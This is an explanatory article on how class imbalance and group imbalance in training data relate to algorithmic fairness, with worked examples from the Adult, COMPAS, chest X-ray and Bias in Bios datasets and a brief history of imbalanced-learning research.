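# Class imbalance and algorithmic fairness: how they are related and why they were studied apart

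## What are class imbalance, group imbalance and algorithmic fairness?

Class imbalance and algorithmic fairness are two subjects in machine learning, where programs called models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Work on class imbalance deals with outcomes that are rare in those examples, such as fraud among bank customers. Work on algorithmic fairness deals with models that treat some groups of people worse than others, for instance by sex or race. The subjects overlap when a group is also rare in the data, because a model trained on few examples of an outcome or a group tends to handle it badly. Some people belong to a rare group and also have a rare outcome.

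Both subjects mostly concern supervised classification. A developer gathers examples, each with features (such as a person's age, schooling and weekly working hours) and a label, which is the example's correct class. A training procedure then adjusts a model until its predictions closely match the labels. The finished model, or classifier, predicts the class of new examples that have no labels. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as an estimated probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and the developer sets a threshold above which the score counts as a yes.

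When there are two classes, the positive class is the one the task singles out. It may be a good outcome, such as "repays" for a lender, or a bad one, such as "fraud" for a fraud detector. False positives therefore involve different people in the two cases, since the lender gives a loan to someone who defaults, while the fraud detector puts an honest customer under suspicion. The positive class can also be the more common one. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) describe a German credit dataset of 1,000 bank customers in which the positive class, "good" risks, outnumbers the bad ones by 2.33 to 1.

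### How a 99% accurate model can miss every case

A confusion matrix sorts a classifier's answers by the true class and the predicted class, which gives four counts:

| | Predicted negative | Predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| Actually negative | True negatives (TN): 10,923 | False positives (FP): 0 |
| Actually positive | False negatives (FN): 260 | True positives (TP): 0 |

The numbers come from a mammography dataset in *SMOTE*, by Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2011), the online copy of a 2002 journal article. Of the dataset's 11,183 samples, 260 are calcifications, and the model here labels every sample normal. Its accuracy, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), is 10,923 / 11,183, or 97.68%. Its true positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), often called recall, and its false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), are both zero because it never labels a sample as a calcification.

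Trained models can reach high accuracy while detecting almost none of the rare class. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) trained four standard classifiers on 900,000 bank records, 1.10% of them fraudulent. Logistic regression and a random forest each reached 99% accuracy with a true positive rate that rounds to 0.00. A support vector machine also reached 99%, by never predicting fraud. Naive Bayes had the lowest accuracy, at 93%, but was the only one that detected much fraud. It caught 34% of the fraudulent records, though about 95% of its alarms were false.

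### The Adult dataset

Researchers in both fields keep returning to one dataset, Adult. It holds 48,842 people who answered the US Current Population Survey of March 1994. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to a public repository in 1996. The task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Chawla and colleagues used it as a case of class imbalance, and Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found more than 300 papers on fairness that had used it. Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla (2022), in *Towards A Holistic View of Bias in Machine Learning*, counted it by income and sex:

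| | Up to $50,000 | Over $50,000 | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 22,732 | 9,918 | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Women | 14,423 | 1,769 | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| Total | 37,155 | 11,687 | 48,842 | 23.9% |

The imbalance ratio is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, 37,155 / 11,687 = 3.18. The group ratio does the same for men and women, 32,650 / 16,192 = 2.02. A group's base rate is the share of its members in the positive class, here high earners. It is 9,918 / 32,650 = 30.4% for men and 1,769 / 16,192 = 10.9% for women. Each combination of class and group is a cell, and the cells are far less even in size than the classes or the groups. Among high earners, men outnumber women by 5.61 to 1, and high-earning women make up only 3.6% of the data.

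Other papers report different figures for Adult. Le Quy and colleagues give a class ratio of 3.03 because they drop 3,620 rows with missing values. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) defines the imbalance ratio as positives divided by all examples, so perfect balance is 0.5 and Adult's ratio would be 0.24.

The class imbalance in Adult also results partly from the choice of $50,000 as the income cut-off. Ding and colleagues report that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994 and the 89th among women, while the median income was $26,000. A cut-off at the median would have divided much the same people into two classes of roughly equal size.

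Because the cut-off is high, a rule that labels everyone a low earner is correct for 76.1% of the whole dataset and 89.1% of the women. The logistic regression that Ding and colleagues trained is correct for 85% of people overall and 92.7% of women. Most of that 92.7% comes from how few women are high earners, so the figure makes women look like the favoured group but gives very little idea of whether the model recognises the 1,769 women who earn above the cut-off.

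### Three reasons a cell can be small

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that is a legally or morally suspect basis for unequal treatment. Protected groups are not always rare in a dataset. Women make up a third of the Adult dataset but 60.4% of a Taiwanese credit-card dataset that Le Quy and colleagues describe. Group imbalance means only that the training data contain far fewer people from one group than from another.

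High-earning women are the smallest of the four cells in Adult because of class imbalance, group imbalance and a class-group association, meaning a difference in base rates between the groups. If all four cells were equal, each would hold about 12,210 people. With the actual numbers of women and high earners but no link between sex and income, the cell for high-earning women would hold 16,192 × 11,687 / 48,842, or about 3,874 people. Class imbalance and group imbalance together account for this drop. The cell actually holds 1,769 people, and the class-group association accounts for the further drop.

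None of these implies another. Here are three invented datasets of 1,000 people, each with one of them and neither of the others:

| Invented dataset | Men, low | Men, high | Women, low | Women, high | Class ratio | Group ratio | Base rates (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance only | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 | 9 | 1 | 10%, 10% |
| Group imbalance only | 450 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 9 | 50%, 50% |
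| Association only | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 80%, 20% |

Association is the easiest to overlook. That dataset is perfectly balanced by class and by sex, so counting either alone does not reveal the association between them. High-earning women and low-earning men each make up a tenth of the dataset, and a model that guesses income from sex alone is right 80% of the time but wrong about all of them.

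Real data come close to this. For the 2001 Dutch census, where the task is to predict who holds a high-level occupation, Le Quy and colleagues report 30,147 men, 30,273 women and a class ratio of 1.10. Yet 62.6% of the men and 32.7% of the women are positives. KDD Census-Income, a larger relative of Adult, is also nearly even by sex (48% men), but its class ratio is 15.3, and its base rates are 10.0% for men and 2.5% for women. The COMPAS records cover criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and are named after the software that scored the defendants' risk of reoffending. The classes are nearly even, with a ratio of 1.20, but men outnumber women by more than four to one.

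Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the distinction into a formula. They divide an input x into core features, which bear on the class y, and an attribute a, which could be a person's sex or the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(y given x) = [P(core given y) / P(core)] × [P(a given y, core) / P(a given core)] × P(y)

Class imbalance enters through the last factor, P(y), which is higher for a common class. Group imbalance and association enter through the middle factor. Under group imbalance, one value of the attribute is much more common than another within the same class. Under association, the attribute is much more common within one class than it is overall. Yang and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, but only when it holds in the training data and not where people use the model. By that standard, not every association between class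 and group is spurious. For example, Adult's gap in base rates reflects what people earned in 1994, and some of it may well persist in the populations where a model is later used.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) treats MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, as a case of spurious correlation, because words like "never" tend to appear in pairs whose sentences contradict each other. But Yang and colleagues list the same dataset only under attribute imbalance.

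### Measures of accuracy and fairness

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness; Dablain and colleagues cite a count of at least 21. One family, individual fairness, requires that similar people receive similar decisions, but it is hard to agree on how to measure similarity. Group fairness is easier to check, by computing a statistic from the confusion matrix of each protected group and comparing the results. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deleting the sex or race column an ineffective way to ensure fairness, because the remaining features can reveal the missing one, as a zip code can reveal race.

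In the definitions below, Ŷ is the predicted class, Y is the true class (1 for positive, 0 for negative) and A is the group. The last column applies the definitions to an invented model, using the real counts from the Adult dataset. The model correctly identifies 60% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women, and misclassifies 10% of low-earning men and 2% of low-earning women as high earners. Its overall accuracy is 84.6%, about the same as a real logistic regression.

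| Measure | Formula | What it protects | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | A rare class, by giving it the same weight as a common one | 75.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest value, over all cells, of P(Ŷ = y given Y = y, A = a) | The cell with the highest error rate, however small | 45% (high-earning women) |
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given A = a) is the same for every group a | Each group's share of positive decisions | Men 25.2%, women 6.7% |
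| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every a | True positives, from a higher risk of rejection in one group | Men 60%, women 45% |
| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, A = a) is the same for every a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0 | The same people, and also negatives, from a higher risk of false alarms in one group | As above, plus false positives: men 10%, women 2% |
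| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, A = a) is the same for every a | The reliability of a positive prediction in each group | Men 72.4%, women 73.4% |

The "group" in worst-group accuracy is normally a cell, meaning one combination of a class and an attribute. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities and measured its accuracy separately on blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women. Average accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst cell was 41.1%. The smallest cell, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs.

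Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity because they saw two problems with demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will when one group has little training data. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model when base rates differ. A perfect classifier on Adult would label 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women high earners, which violates demographic parity. The second objection assumes that the labels fairly record what people deserve, an assumption that Dablain and colleagues, for example, make openly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require proportionate selection, but hard to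 justify for predicting who will reoffend.

Equalized odds has its own weakness, because a useless model can satisfy it. The rule that labels everyone a low earner has true and false positive rates of zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity. On imbalanced data, this rule also has high plain accuracy, so a fairness score means little without a measure such as balanced accuracy beside it.

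The invented model comes within a point of predictive parity while failing equalized odds by a wide margin, and that is no accident of the numbers. Chouldechova derives an identity that holds within any group. Write p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the quantity that predictive parity equalises. Then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

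If a model has the same PPV and the same TPR for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for them must differ unless it makes no false positives. On Adult, p / (1 − p) is 0.436 for men and 0.123 for women, so such a model would wrongly label low-earning men as high earners about 3.6 times as often as low-earning women.

This mathematics was behind a well-known dispute over the COMPAS software. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave high-risk scores to Black defendants nearly twice as often as to white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the software, replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Both were right, which was possible because the groups had different recorded reoffending rates. The rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so neither outcome was rare. The conflict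 came from the class-group association, and adding more examples of either group at the same base rates would not have removed it.

### Oversampling, reweighting and SMOTE

The usual fixes for class imbalance change the training data or how much each example counts. Random oversampling copies examples of the rare class until the classes are the same size, which on Adult means adding 25,468 copies of high earners. Undersampling evens the classes by discarding examples of the common class, along with whatever information they held.

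Reweighting raises the penalty for errors on rare examples without changing the data. In Adult, multiplying the penalty for errors on high earners by 3.18 would give the two classes equal total weight. A developer can apply any of these methods to cells instead of classes, for instance by giving each of the four cells its own weight.

Chawla and colleagues illustrate a drawback of copying with decision trees, which classify by dividing the space of features into boxes. Copies of a rare example all lie at the same point, so the tree draws ever smaller boxes around the training examples and gets little better at recognising new ones. Their alternative, SMOTE (the synthetic minority over-sampling technique), creates new examples that lie between existing ones. It takes an example of the rare class, finds its nearest neighbours within that class (five, in their version) and picks one at random.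 It then subtracts the example from the neighbour, feature by feature, multiplies the difference by a random number between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the original example.

In the article's illustration, the example is (6, 4) and its neighbour is (4, 3). The difference is (−2, −1), so a random number of 0.5 gives the synthetic example (5, 3.5). Trees trained on such points have larger, less specific boxes for the rare class. On the mammography data, at the higher rates of oversampling, these trees were also much smaller than trees trained on copies and found more of the calcifications.

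SMOTE uses neighbours from the same class, without regard to protected groups. In the Adult dataset, 85% of high earners are men, so about 85% of the synthetic high earners will be generated from a man's record.

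## How does being rare in the training data lead to worse predictions?

Being rare in the training data can worsen predictions in at least four ways. Rare examples have little weight in the average loss that training minimises, and a low base rate keeps predicted probabilities low. Small samples give noisy estimates, and a flexible model can memorise rare examples without learning what they have in common. All of these can affect both rare classes and rare groups, but a low base rate harms a rare group only if the group also has a smaller share of positives.

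### Average loss favours what is common

Most training procedures give each prediction a penalty, or loss, and adjust the model until the average loss over all the training examples is as small as possible. If a share α of the examples comes from a minority group, then:

average loss = α × (minority's average loss) + (1 − α) × (majority's average loss)

When the minority's share α is 10%, an improvement for the majority counts nine times as much as an equal improvement for the minority. This does harm when the groups need different rules and a single model has to serve both, but not when one rule suits everybody.

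*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) gives the example of predicting success at college from scores on the SAT, a US admissions test. Majority applicants hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, so the same score means less for them than for minority applicants. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the 900 majority applicants succeed if they score above 1300, and the 100 minority applicants if they score above 1200. A fifth of each group scores between 1200 and 1300, spread evenly. A model that uses one cut-off for everyone makes these errors:

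| Cut-off | Majority errors | Minority errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | 180 | 0 | 82% |
| 1250 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1300 | 0 | 20 | 98% |

A cut-off of 1300 gives the fewest errors, and all 20 are cases where it rejects a minority applicant who would have succeeded. In this example, 1300 is the best cut-off for any minority share below half, because lowering it always creates more errors than it removes. If the chance of success rose gradually with score, the best cut-off would be a compromise that moved closer to 1300 as the minority got smaller.

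A model can have a low average loss but a high loss for some group because that group is a small part of the data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) call this representation disparity in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. One of their examples is speech recognition, where overall accuracy is high but errors on minority accents are common.

How much worse the predictions are for the minority depends on the loss function. In another of their examples, the model must predict one number for everyone, and the right number is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the rest. If the loss is the distance from the right number, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts −1, which gives the majority a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2. If the loss is the squared distance, the average is lowest at −0.8, with losses of 0.04 and 3.24. Predicting 0 would give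 everyone a loss of 1 under either measure, but the average would be higher.

Minimizing the average loss can hurt rare classes as well as rare groups, and it hurts rare classes more often. The same rule may work for two groups, but when positives and negatives have the same features, the model has to get one of them wrong. Getting the less common one wrong usually gives the lowest average loss. Dablain and colleagues rely on this parallel between rare classes and rare groups when they argue that class imbalance and unfairness are "two sides of the same coin".

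### A low base rate keeps probabilities below the threshold

Even a model that estimates probabilities perfectly can miss most of a rare class. Bayes' theorem has a simple form when written with odds, p / (1 − p), instead of probabilities:

odds after seeing the features = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common those features are among positives than among negatives. The table below assumes a ratio of 5. The odds for men and women are their odds of being high earners in the Adult dataset, and the odds of fraud come from the bank records that Yalcin and colleagues used.

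| Population | Odds before | Probability after | Likelihood ratio needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 1 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Men in Adult | 0.436 | 68.6% | 2.3 |
| Women in Adult | 0.123 | 38.0% | 8.2 |
| Bank records | 0.011 | 5.3% | 90 |

With a 50% threshold, the model labels the man a high earner and the woman a low earner on equally strong evidence. The remaining features may have the same effect even without the sex column.

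If the model's probabilities are right, a threshold of 50% gives the fewest errors overall. But it is a bad choice if missing a positive does more harm than a false alarm, or if positives are more common where people use the model than they were in the training data.

This calculation doesn't depend on a group's size. If women made up 1% of the Adult dataset but 30.4% of them were high earners, as with men, their odds would be the same as men's. A low base rate is therefore a matter of class imbalance, and it affects protected groups through the class-group association.

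It is also the easiest of these problems to correct. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, divided a network's output for each class by that class's share of the training data. This raised accuracy on test sets with equal classes, but it did not make the network better at telling the classes apart. They measured that ability with the AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, so it is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. Moving the threshold does not change the AUC, so if rarity lowers it, rarity has done more than push probabilities below the threshold.

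### Class imbalance on its own

Buda and colleagues found that it does lower the AUC, in an experiment that varied class imbalance and involved no protected groups. They took three image collections, removed training images from some of the classes, and tested the networks on equal numbers of images from every class. The largest collection was ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of photographs:

| Share of classes made rare | Images per rare class | Images per common class | AUC |
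|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 80% | 20 | 1,000 | 96.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 90.1% to 90.7% (three runs) |

The last row overstates the effect of imbalance because its training set had only about a tenth of the original images. Some of the fall would have occurred with any training set that small.

Their results on the two smaller collections, one of handwritten digits and the other of small photographs of ten kinds of object, help separate the effect of imbalance from that of having too few images. Random oversampling only copies existing images, so it adds no information, yet it improved the AUC in almost every case. Part of the harm must therefore have come from the classes' unequal weight in training. But the AUC stayed below its level on the full dataset, so losing the variety of the removed images also mattered. On ImageNet, oversampling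 did not help.

The harm also depended on how hard the task was. The researchers needed an imbalance about 100 times as severe on the digits to produce a drop in performance similar to the one on the photographs.

### Few examples give noisy estimates

Average loss and base rates depend on the proportions in the data, while the noise in an estimate depends on the number of examples. Suppose 30% of the people with certain features repay a loan late, and a model has to estimate that rate from n of them. The typical error of the estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), which is 9.2 percentage points for 25 people and 0.9 points for 2,500. A group that makes up 1% of ten million records still has 100,000 people, so estimates about them can be precise. The model's predictions for them may still be poor, because their weight in the average loss is only 1%.

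Noise affects both rare classes and rare groups, and it affects small cells most. In two collections of chest X-rays that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest cell had 506 of 167,093 training images in one and 574 of 338,134 in the other.

Unlike the other mechanisms, noise can push the model in either direction, so a different sample could have produced a model that suits the rare group better. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that sampling error can raise one group's error and lower the other's even when the overall loss hardly changes. A developer who aims for a particular balance between the two groups' errors may therefore end up with a different one.

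Noise also limits one remedy for the SAT problem, training a separate model for each group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, tried this in preliminary tests and found that error rates rose for both groups. Each model had fewer examples and could learn nothing from the other group's data.

### Flexible models can memorise rare examples

An overparameterized model can fit every training example perfectly, either by using features that members of a class share or by memorising details peculiar to individual examples. Memorised details don't help it predict new examples.

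Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explain in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* why this harms a rare class more than a common one. In their theory, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and a support vector machine separates the clouds with the flat boundary that has the largest margin. One of their simulations used 10,000 training points in 4,000 dimensions, with 15% of the points from the rare class. With so many dimensions, the machine could tilt its boundary to fit random variation in individual points, and it classified every training point correctly.

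The scores of new points formed two bell curves whose tails crossed the boundary, so some of the points fell on the wrong side. The training scores followed the same two curves, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin was at the margin instead. This had happened to more than half of the rare class's training points, so most of that class's apparent fit came from chance features of the training sample.

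The ratio of dimensions to examples limits how much of this shifting can take place in total. Shifting the rare class uses up little of the allowance, because it has few points. The boundary with the largest margin therefore lies too close to where new members of the rare class will fall. For new points, the error rates approach:

- rare class: Φ(−s − b)
- common class: Φ(−s + b)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number s measures how well the machine has found the direction that separates the classes, and b is the offset of the boundary, which is negative when the boundary is too close to the rare class. If s is 1.2 and b is −0.8, the machine misclassifies 34% of the rare class and 2% of the common class. Moving the boundary until b is zero would make both error rates 12%.

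However, moving the boundary does not change s. Lyu and colleagues prove that even with the best offset, error rates rise as the rare class becomes rarer. A better offset can correct the imbalance between the two error rates, but the model has still learned less about what separates the classes.

The theory describes an idealised case, but Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern in gene-expression data, photographs and film reviews. *Analyzing Overfitting under Class Imbalance in Neural Networks for Image Segmentation* (2021) reports something close to it in networks that classify each part of an image. On new images, the scores of the rare classes moved towards the decision boundary and sometimes across it, while those of the background stayed where they were. The rarest class moved the furthest, and training on less data made the shift larger.

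Rare groups can suffer in the same way if the model can use a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of increasing size to recognise blond hair in the celebrity photographs, where blond men are the smallest of the four cells. They gave each cell the same total weight. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images in its worst cell. Large networks misclassified no training images, but they misclassified over 60% of the test images of blond men, their worst cell. Their average error was lower than the small network's, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them.

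According to the paper, this happens because training tends to favour solutions that require less memorising. Suppose that in 3,000 photographs, a person's sex predicts hair colour correctly 90% of the time, while the visible hair does so only 80% of the time because of poor lighting. A network that relies on sex has 300 exceptions to memorise, and one that relies on hair has 600. Training therefore tends to produce the network that relies on sex, which will fail on new pictures of blond men.

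Simulated data supported this account, with flexibility doing harm only when some cells were rare and the shortcut was informative. When 90% of the examples were in the cells that fit the shortcut, large models had an error of about 55% on their worst cell, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers made the cells equal in size or replaced the shortcut with random noise, large models did best even on the worst cell.

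### Which gaps more data can close

Chen and colleagues divide the difference in error between two groups into three parts, each with its own remedy. The definitions assume that a developer trains the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size. For a yes-or-no prediction about a person with given features:

- Noise is how often the true outcome differs from the best possible prediction from those features.
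- Bias is 1 if the majority vote of all the models differs from that best prediction, and 0 if it agrees.
- Variance is how often a single model differs from the majority vote. It counts as negative where the majority vote is itself wrong, because departing from a wrong vote helps.

Averaging over the people in each group gives the expected gap:

gap = | difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance |

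The three differences can have opposite signs, so a small gap may hide large differences that cancel out.

| Part | How rarity can contribute | Effect of more data from the same source | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | The shared model fits the majority's rule | Little | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The group has few examples, or the model memorises them | Shrinks it | Collecting more examples of the rare group |
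| Noise | Only through a low base rate | None | Measuring further features |

Even the best possible prediction misses every positive whose probability is below 50%, such as the woman at 38.0% in the earlier table. When researchers compare false negative rates, these misses count as noise, and more data of the same kind would not remove them. More generally, Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can be expected to have a gap of zero unless it uses new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model.

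They tested the approach on the Adult dataset with a random forest that did not use the sex column. The forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, and it wrongly labelled 3.3% of low-earning women and 11.1% of low-earning men as high earners. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. They extended the fitted curves and estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates, and the latter is about the same as the gap the forest already had. These projections are rough because, as the researchers note, it is hard to estimate where such curves level off.

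The remaining gap may be partly due to the features. Among people in executive and managerial jobs, the forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other occupations, where it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help more than data on more people.

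Their second case shows that the rarest group is not always the worst served, because some groups are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to their size. They predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. The error was highest for the 14.8% of patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "Other". Base rates do not explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had very different errors.

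In a third case, a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews had a mean squared error of 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. Rarity seemed to explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues estimated that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented sex could remove it.

### Chest X-rays with different shares of women

The groups in Adult and the hospital records differed in other ways besides size. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) separated size from those other differences by changing the share of women in the training data. They used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 diseases. Each training set had 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% showed women. They kept the number of cases of each disease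 equal between the male and female images. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured the AUC separately for men and women.

Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. The same tendency appeared in a second X-ray collection and with two other network designs.

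A low base rate cannot explain the drop in AUC, because both sexes had the same number of cases and AUC does not depend on a threshold. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to anatomical differences that change the images. If they are right, the networks learned rules that suited the more common anatomy, or were trained on too few examples of the other.

They also found no significant difference between training on an even split and training only on the sex being tested. Replacing half the images of women with images of men, for example, improved predictions for men without making them measurably worse for women. A deep network is flexible enough to learn both kinds of anatomy, but this result need not hold for other tasks. In the SAT example, a single cut-off cannot help one group without harming the other.

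### Occupations predicted from biographies

In the X-ray study, women were rare across the whole training set. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied people who are rare within a class, such as female surgeons or male nurses. They collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which states the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest.

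The classifiers tended to do worse on whichever sex was less common in an occupation. For the simplest one, which uses only the words in a biography, the share of women in an occupation had a correlation of 0.85 with women's true positive rate minus men's. This classifier correctly classified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons.

A recruiter who relied on it would make a rare group rarer still. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, but among the surgeons that the classifier recognised, their share was:

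(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the less common sex makes up an even smaller share of the people a classifier correctly recognises whenever that sex also has the lower true positive rate. If a second classifier with the same rates then screened the people the first had recognised, the share of women would fall to 9.2%. In the researchers' own simulations, the gap between the rates widened as a group shrank, which speeds up the decline.

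Part of the effect comes directly from words that reveal a person's sex. When the researchers swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she" and removed first names, the simplest classifier changed its prediction for 5.5% of the biographies. Base rates would lead one to expect this, because "she" makes "surgeon" less probable in the training data. Deleting names and pronouns before training narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but the correlation was still 0.74. A separate model could still guess the person's sex correctly from the other words about two times in three.

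The study does not show how much of the remaining gap is due to rarity. Male and female surgeons may have different specialties or describe their work differently, which would make some biographies harder to classify regardless of how many surgeons of each gender were in the training set.

Language models made this question harder to study, because they can classify a biography after seeing only a few examples in their instructions, and developers often do not disclose their training data. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, tested models of that time, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on biographies, tweets and posts with hate speech. Adding ten random examples usually improved performance but widened the gaps between groups in about 60% of cases. Choosing examples equally from both sexes, or only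 from the sex of the person being classified, did not reliably narrow the gaps. Balancing ten examples is very different from balancing the training data, so we can learn little about rarity itself from these results. They do suggest that developers cannot rely on well-chosen examples to make up for what the model learned earlier.

### When badly served users leave

So far the training data have stayed the same while the model learned. Many companies, however, retrain their models on data from current users, and people who get poor results may stop using the product. Hashimoto and colleagues describe this with a simple rule for the size of each group:

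users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

Suppose the share of users who stay each round is 1 minus their group's error rate. If that error rate is constant, the group's size levels off at the number of new users per round divided by the error rate. With 1,000 new users per round, a group with 5% errors levels off at 20,000 people, and a group with 50% errors at 2,000. The smaller group then has less weight in the next round's average loss, and its error rate may rise again.

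The groups don't have to start out unequal in size. In one simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of 1,000 and a rule that worked well for both. Chance fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and each retraining then fit the larger group better and the smaller one worse. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in their illustration almost none of the data came from that group after 500 rounds.

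Their example with the numbers −1 and +1 shows how fragile an equal start can be. If the loss is the distance from the right number and the groups are exactly equal in size, 0 is one of several equally good choices. If one group has even one extra member, the only best choice is that group's number. The fair solution is therefore unstable, whatever one assumes about how readily people leave.

The researchers also tested the idea on people, using an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They trained versions of it on different mixes of the two dialects, asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets with its help, and then asked whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the numbers of users would change over time, so the loop is still a projection from what people said after one short task.

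Whether people leave because of errors also depends on the product. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that users of a speech system may stay if it recognises them correctly, while applicants for loans or jobs may stay if they are accepted. A lender could therefore lose a group even if it judges the group's applicants accurately, because it turns most of them down.

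## Why did the two research areas develop separately?

Research on class imbalance, often called imbalanced learning, began with attempts to detect rare events such as oil spills and fraud. Fairness research began as a response to discrimination law. By 2008, when computer scientists began writing about discrimination, imbalanced learning already had workshops, benchmark datasets and the oversampling method SMOTE. Several researchers have since pointed out that people in each field paid little attention to the other, but they say much less about why, so the reasons are largely inferred.

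### Imbalanced learning grew out of detection problems

In the 1990s, researchers who applied machine learning to practical tasks kept finding that the class they cared about was rare. Chawla and colleagues mention fraudulent phone calls, text classification and oil spills in satellite images. They describe a 1996 study in which Solberg and Solberg had 42 examples of oil slicks and 2,471 of look-alikes. A model trained on those data would have missed many slicks, so the researchers drew 100 examples from each class, using some slicks more than once. The resulting decision tree misclassified 14% of the slicks and 4% of the look-alikes.

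Researchers working on class imbalance had little contact with each other until 31 July 2000, when AAAI, an association of AI researchers, hosted a workshop in Austin, Texas. The workshop's call for papers, *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), said that earlier attempts at the problem had "remained isolated". It also criticised researchers for designing and testing most learning systems on toy problems or carefully made benchmarks, which usually had balanced classes, unlike real data. A factory, for example, has many recordings of working machines and few of failed ones.

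Japkowicz and Holte write in *Workshop Report* that the participants paid a lot of attention to evaluating models on imbalanced classes. They also distinguished imbalance from having a small sample, a distinction that applies equally to rare groups.

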